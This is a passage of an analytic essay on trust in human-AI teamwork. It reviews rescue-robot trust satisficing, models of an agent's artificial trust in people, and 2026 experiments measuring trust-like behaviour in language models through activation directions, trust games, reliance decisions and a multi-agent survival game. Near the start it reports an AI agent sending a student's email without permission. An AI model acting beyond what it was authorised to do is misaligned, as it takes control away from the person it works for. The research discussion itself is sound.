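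Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. A person who feels it may think the agent did the work well, but wishes it had not acted without permission. They identified regret from the students' written comments, not from ratings, so the study does not show how strong it was. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the fall in trust may be due to the quality of the work.

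They suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is visible to others and impossible to undo, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They acknowledge that the comparison with the assignment only partly supports this, because the two tasks differed in several ways. In the assignment, the agent only identified which file to submit, and the student could check it before handing it in.

Wanting to approve an email doesn't necessarily mean that someone distrusts the agent. A student may trust the agent to write well and still want to decide what her professor receives, just as Ana may trust the ambulance agent and still check it. A log would record that the student requested an email and the agent sent it, but not this wish or the regret.

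### Seeking only enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams aim for enough trust to do the task, which they call trust satisficing. Their proposal is for people and robots who search dangerous places together, often without having met before. People can't fill in questionnaires during a rescue, so the system would estimate trust from observable proxies, such as how often a person overrides a robot, how closely they monitor it and how near they stay to it.

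The system would compare its estimate of trust with the level the task requires. If trust was too low, a robot could explain itself or apologise, or the team could give a person more control so that the task required less trust. If trust was too high, the robot could warn people about its limits. The required level can also rise while trust stays the same, for example when a robot mapping an empty building finds an injured civilian.

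Reducing the need for trust is the most useful part of the proposal. After a train crash, the ambulance agent could list the calls and leave the ranking to the controllers, without first having to gain their trust. The service could decide whether to limit the agent in this way based on the danger and the agent's record with similar calls, without measuring anyone's trust.

The rest of the proposal depends on a definition of trust. Webb and Hunt define it as capability, predictability and integrity, but a proxy may not capture all three. In an experiment with 22 participants, each of whom worked with two robots, they found that changes in trust were correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot she used most. They measured trust with a questionnaire before and after the mission, so the evidence that movement indicates trust depends on how well the questionnaire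 measured it. If people's answers mainly reflected the robots' capability, a rescue team could learn little about integrity from the proxy.

The experimenters also interrupted communication with the robots in some missions. An interruption could make people trust a robot less and separately make it harder for them to move in step with the robot, so trust could be correlated with moving in step even if neither affected the other.

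Someone also has to decide how much trust is enough. If enough trust is whatever amount makes people use the agent, then Ben has enough and Ana, who keeps checking, may have too little. A system that used this definition might leave Ben alone and try to reassure Ana, even though her checks catch the agent's errors.

The ambulance service could avoid the problem by setting targets for behaviour instead of trust. It might require controllers to catch nine in ten of the agent's errors and accept nearly all of its correct recommendations. It could test this with planted errors, without having to define trust. But the results would hold only for conditions like those in the test, so the service would not learn from them that Ben may stop following the agent once he has time to check.

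## Whether an AI agent can itself trust its teammates

The ambulance agent and the controllers depend on each other. When the agent ranks a cardiac arrest first, the caller gets an ambulance only if a controller acts on the ranking. If the agent could estimate which controllers would act, and how well, it could decide which controller should get a call and when to repeat a warning.

Most research studies human trust in AI agents rather than the agents' trust in their teammates. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, describe human trust in robots as the main concern of current work. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) points out that a team model that leaves out the robot's trust implies that the robot trusts its human partner either unconditionally or not at all. Unconditional trust can be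 dangerous, and a robot with no trust has to verify every human action, which slows the work.

### Definitions made for people

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which includes feeling, and Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable. Both definitions fit an AI agent badly, because nobody has shown that such an agent feels anything and it is unclear what it could lose. If Ben ignores a correct recommendation, a caller may die and the ambulance service may face a lawsuit, but the agent moves on to the next call. Its goal of reducing waits is at risk, but that makes it vulnerable only in the sense that a thermostat is vulnerable when an open window keeps the room from reaching the set temperature.

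In *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023), Hunt, Baber and colleagues object that trust questionnaires assume mental and cultural abilities that robots lack. They propose three measures that both people and robots can use. Capability is whether a teammate suits the task, predictability is whether it is likely to succeed at a given place and time, and integrity is whether its actions support the team and respect legal principles.

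Their version of integrity describes an agent's actions rather than its character. Suppose a search robot leaves an area to save its battery. This does no harm if nobody needs the robot, but it counts against the robot if a teammate is trapped there. An observer can judge the action without guessing at the robot's internal state, and these judgements together form the robot's reputation.

Hunt and colleagues think programmers can give robots goals and legal rules, but doubt that anyone can codify social values precisely enough to program them. A robot would therefore judge a teammate's integrity by goals and rules, while a person would also use values. As a result, people and robots could see the same action and disagree about the teammate's integrity.

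On the proposed ladder of trust, a teammate moves up or down as others learn more about it. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, tried out the idea in a simulation where four software agents explored a maze. A red square was a token for one agent to collect but a trap for others, so agents could pursue their own goals or help their teammates. A combined score for capability, predictability and integrity rose and fell during the task, as the researchers expected.

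The simulation shows that a program can keep such a score, but not that the score matches anyone's trust, because the simulation included no people and the researchers chose the agents' capability ratings themselves. The ladder could still affect who does a job, since the team might pass over the most capable teammate if that teammate has a low score and choose the next most capable one.

### Estimating what a person can and will do

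Artificial trust is an AI agent's estimate of how far it can depend on a teammate. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, credits the term to a 2021 paper by Azevedo-Sá and colleagues. Some researchers object to the word "trust" and prefer "expectation" or "reliance". A separate term is useful because it doesn't imply that an agent's trust works the same way as a person's.

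In Centeio Jorge's model, trust is a belief about how trustworthy someone is for a particular task in particular circumstances. The agent can't observe qualities such as honesty directly, so it infers them from cues in the person's behaviour. If it uses the three qualities from Mayer and colleagues, it calculates

Trust = w₁ × believed ability + w₂ × believed benevolence + w₃ × believed integrity

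The weights depend on the task. Ability might matter most for lifting a heavy rock, and integrity for a morally sensitive decision.

Adding the qualities can give a fairly high score to someone who can't do the job. With equal weights, a controller who is perfectly kind and honest but doesn't know how to guide a caller through resuscitation would score 0.67. Castelfranchi and Falcone avoid this by multiplying, so a zero for ability makes the whole score zero.

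The agent may also need to estimate how much the person trusts it. Centeio Jorge describes a car in which a human driver follows an AI agent's instructions, and the agent takes over in dangerous situations. If the agent tells the driver not to change lanes, whether she obeys depends partly on how much she trusts it, so an agent that misjudges her trust may misjudge when to take over.

To find cues an agent could use to judge whether to trust a human teammate, Centeio Jorge had 54 people help two artificial agents collect items in a simulated supermarket. The experiment varied the participants' ability, benevolence and integrity across four conditions. These qualities affected participants' behaviour somewhat, but it depended mainly on their strategy and on whether a task seemed worth the effort. Centeio Jorge therefore replaced the three qualities with competence and willingness.

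In another experiment, participants worked with two virtual robots on a search-and-rescue task. One robot gave them tasks they had said they were willing to do, and the other divided the effort equally. Participants wanted a robot to consider their wishes when a task was not critical, but to put efficiency first when the task was urgent. By this standard, the ambulance agent could let Carla choose between routine calls but should assign a cardiac arrest to whoever will handle it best.

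Nobody can directly check whether an agent's estimate of a person's trustworthiness is right, because there is no true value to compare it with. Centeio Jorge suggests comparing the team's results with those of a simple program that trusts everyone equally. But the team could get good results even if the agent treated one person unfairly. If the agent rated Ben as unwilling to take difficult calls and stopped sending them to him, he would have no chance to prove it wrong.

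An agent can have artificial trust without feeling or risking anything. This can count as trust if trust is defined as a belief about trustworthiness, but Mayer and colleagues would call it a reason for trust.

### The idea of trust inside a language model

Designers built an estimate of trust into Centeio Jorge's agent. A language model may have learned something similar from human writing, and researchers published four different tests of this in 2026.

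In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) examined how trust is represented in GPT-J-6B, a small language model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They used another model to write 100 one-line stories in which a software engineer called Katherine trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 in which she does not. They ran both sets through GPT-J-6B, averaged its internal activity for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that represents trust.

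They did the same for ideas that appear in five human theories of trust, such as competence and risk, and compared each idea's direction with the direction for trust. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite direction. They counted an idea as closely related to trust if its similarity was above 0.6. Only about a fifth of pairs in a separate set of 60 concepts reached that level.

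| Theory | Average similarity to trust | Closely related ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Castelfranchi | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

Mayer's theory comes last because of two ideas, risk (−0.85) and benevolence (−0.14). Without them, its average would be 0.72, almost the same as Castelfranchi's. The stories about risk were also a poor test of the theory. They varied whether Katherine was willing to take a risk to help Alice, whereas Mayer and colleagues mean a willingness to depend on Alice. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which theory the model's idea of trust resembles most.

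This test treats trust as a concept that gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. However we define trust, the result is a finding about GPT-J-6B's concepts, not evidence that the model trusts anyone. A model can have a concept of trust without trusting anyone, just as a novelist can write convincingly about jealousy without being jealous.

Debnath and colleagues suggest that developers could add such directions to a model's internal activity to change how it behaves. If adding the direction for trust made a model check a teammate's work less often, this would connect the model's concept of trust to its behaviour.

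### What language models expect in the trust game

Economists often study trust with a two-player game. In the version used here, each player starts with $10. The first player, the trustor, may send some of this money to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends, and the trustee decides how much to give back. If the trustor sends $5, the trustee receives $15. The trustor ends up with $11 and the trustee with $19 if the trustee then returns $6, but with $5 and $25 if the trustee returns nothing.

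The share that the trustee returns measures trustworthiness. The trustor breaks even if the trustee returns a third. In experiments with people, trustees return 37.2 per cent on average, so trusting a stranger is slightly profitable.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested 20 language models. They showed each model the results of five earlier games and asked what share the next trustee would return. They then used the answer to generate five new results to show the model, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The original information gradually disappears over the rounds, so the final answers reflect the model's own expectations.

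GPT-4.1's answers came closest to the human results. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns from trustees than people do, while some other models' answers clustered around two values. GPT-4.1's predictions also varied with the description of the trustor. It predicted a return of about 18 per cent to someone neither warm nor competent, 20 per cent to someone only competent, 35 per cent to someone only warm, and 45 per cent to someone who was both.

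Yan and colleagues interpret the answers as showing how far a model would itself repay trust. But their prompt asked the model to imagine being a behavioural economist and predict what another player would do. Someone who expects strangers to return a third of the money might return nothing herself. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 play the trustee, its earlier predictions helped to explain what it returned, but only slightly better than the human results did (a correlation of 0.823 compared with 0.817).

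Yan and colleagues define trust as voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about another player. The models sent no money, so by this definition the experiment measured their beliefs but not their trust. The result fits better with the view that trust is perceived trustworthiness, because a model's prediction of how much strangers will return is a reasonable measure of how trustworthy it takes them to be. To test the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe, researchers would have to make the model the trustor and measure how much it sends.

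### Whether models rely on partners to the right degree

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested decisions instead of predictions. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with unreliable partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it or help with it. Each scenario includes the costs and how likely the partners are to fail, so they could calculate which decision had the lowest expected cost over the remaining steps.

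In 15 scenarios, the best first decision had a slightly higher immediate cost but gave the model useful information about a partner. In one, the model could either reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on only one adviser. Reserving both routes had a slightly lower immediate cost (1.837 compared with 1.860), but relying on one adviser would show whether that adviser was right, and it lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681.

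| Model | Correct decisions | Scenarios with all three correct | Chose to learn, out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

Many models also tested their partners too often. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was not to test a partner at the start, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 and Gemini in 26. In 17 of the 32, no test, even a free one, could have reduced later costs, but Sonnet still bought one in 15.

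Sonnet did respond to evidence. Across 36 pairs of histories, it changed its decision exactly when the best decision changed, but both decisions were correct in only 31 pairs. In one of the other five, it had to choose a contract for a partner. The best choice was an ordinary contract after a success and one that rewarded good performance after a failure. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guarantee after the failure, so it was right to become more cautious after the failure but was too cautious in both cases.

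In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence, which did not reliably help. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Having the right belief about a partner was therefore not enough to ensure that a model acted on it correctly.

The test treats well-placed trust as reliance that keeps expected losses as low as possible. Its results are good evidence about appropriate reliance, but they would not carry over to every definition of trust. The program that calculated the correct answers would score 100 per cent, yet few people would say it trusts anyone. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude is even further from what the test rewards, since the best strategy is to question a partner whenever doing so reduces expected losses.

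### How trust between agents forms and breaks

The fourth experiment, from *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), let models build a history with a teammate. Four agents played a survival game. Three were copies of the same model, and the fourth was a simple program whose answers Chen controlled. To escape, one agent had to volunteer a password made up of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles, but each agent had only its own puzzle. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong password killed the volunteer, and if nobody volunteered, the game eliminated an agent at random.

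Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked when it could remember earlier games. This comparison separates trust from the model's general caution. Researchers can't make it for Ana, because they can't erase her memory of the agent's record.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable fourth teammate | Change | After that teammate failed in the first game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
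| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four larger models checked far less once they had a record to judge by. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the fall for GPT-5.4-mini was statistically significant. Checking too much was also dangerous in this game. Among agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, 99 per cent of deaths occurred because nobody had volunteered a password.

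A failure in the first game usually led to more checking, but Sonnet checked just as much as it did with a teammate that never failed. Failures in the fourth and fifth games, after trust had had time to form, raised Sonnet's average from 2.20 to 2.87 checks. After a first-game failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48 per cent of its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 7 per cent without memory, while Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks across the team.

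Trust came back more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of failures mattered. When the fourth teammate failed in the first two games, Sonnet later aimed 57 per cent of its checks at that teammate, compared with 24 per cent when the failures came in the first and fifth games. The Beta model would treat the two records alike. Chen suggests that the models remember a short story about each teammate, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story. Another possible reason is that the agents had to infer a wrong answer from a disagreement or a volunteer's death, and two failures in a row may have been easier to trace to one teammate.

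A weakness of Chen's main measure is that it counts checks on the whole team, not just on the fourth teammate, whose reliability Chen controlled. Multiplying the average number of checks by the share aimed at that teammate gives a rough estimate of how many it received. By this estimate, checks on the fourth teammate fell by about 0.14 per game for GPT-5.1, out of a total fall of 2.38, and by about 1.0 out of 3.5 for Opus. Most of the change was in how often copies of the same model checked one another. The measure therefore reflects trust in the team more than trust in the fourth teammate.

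Chen defines trust as holding back from checking a partner, depending on the partner's record, when checking has a downside. This definition makes no claim about what a model believes. If trust is a kind of reliance, the result holds as a finding about trust. GPT-5.1 comes close to trust by Nguyen's definition when it almost stops checking, but we would also need to know whether it would dismiss small reasons for doubt. Mayer and colleagues require the trustor to accept a risk, but a model that "dies" in the game loses only its score.

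### Trust that works, or writing about trust

On one reading of these results, the functional one, an agent trusts if it has a state that plays the role trust plays in a team. The state should depend on a teammate's record, reduce needless checking and weaken when the teammate fails. The larger models in Chen's game largely fit this description, and GPT-5.6 Sol relied on its partners almost perfectly. On this view, what the state is made of doesn't matter, just as an artificial heart counts as a heart if it pumps blood.

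On the other reading, language models only reproduce how people write about trust. A model that has learned from stories about trusted friends, warm strangers and unreliable colleagues could predict a higher return for a warm trustor, or act more cautiously after repeated failures, without any state that works like trust. This would also explain why Sonnet 5 became more cautious at the right moments but chose the wrong safeguards. In stories, sensible people are careful after a failure, but writers rarely work out how much those people lose by taking extra care.

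The second reading, that an agent only imitates trust, needs more support than the fact that models learned from people. Children also learn whom to trust partly from stories, and we don't conclude that their trust is an imitation. The first reading, that an agent trusts if it has a state that functions as trust, doesn't answer philosophers who think trust requires feelings or responsibility, because a state can function that way without either.

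To test the two readings, researchers could rerun Chen's game with the same facts but describe the "teammates" as numbered data sources and leave out any mention of dying or escaping. If the models still checked reliable sources less often than unreliable ones, they would be responding to the sources' records rather than to a familiar story about teamwork. If that difference disappeared, the second reading would look much stronger.

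The ambulance service could run a similar test before letting the agent decide who gets which call. The test could give the agent two controllers with identical records, one who writes friendly messages and one who writes curt ones. If the agent sent the difficult calls to the friendly controller, it would be responding to warmth, as GPT-4.1 did in the trust game, and the service should not let it assign calls.
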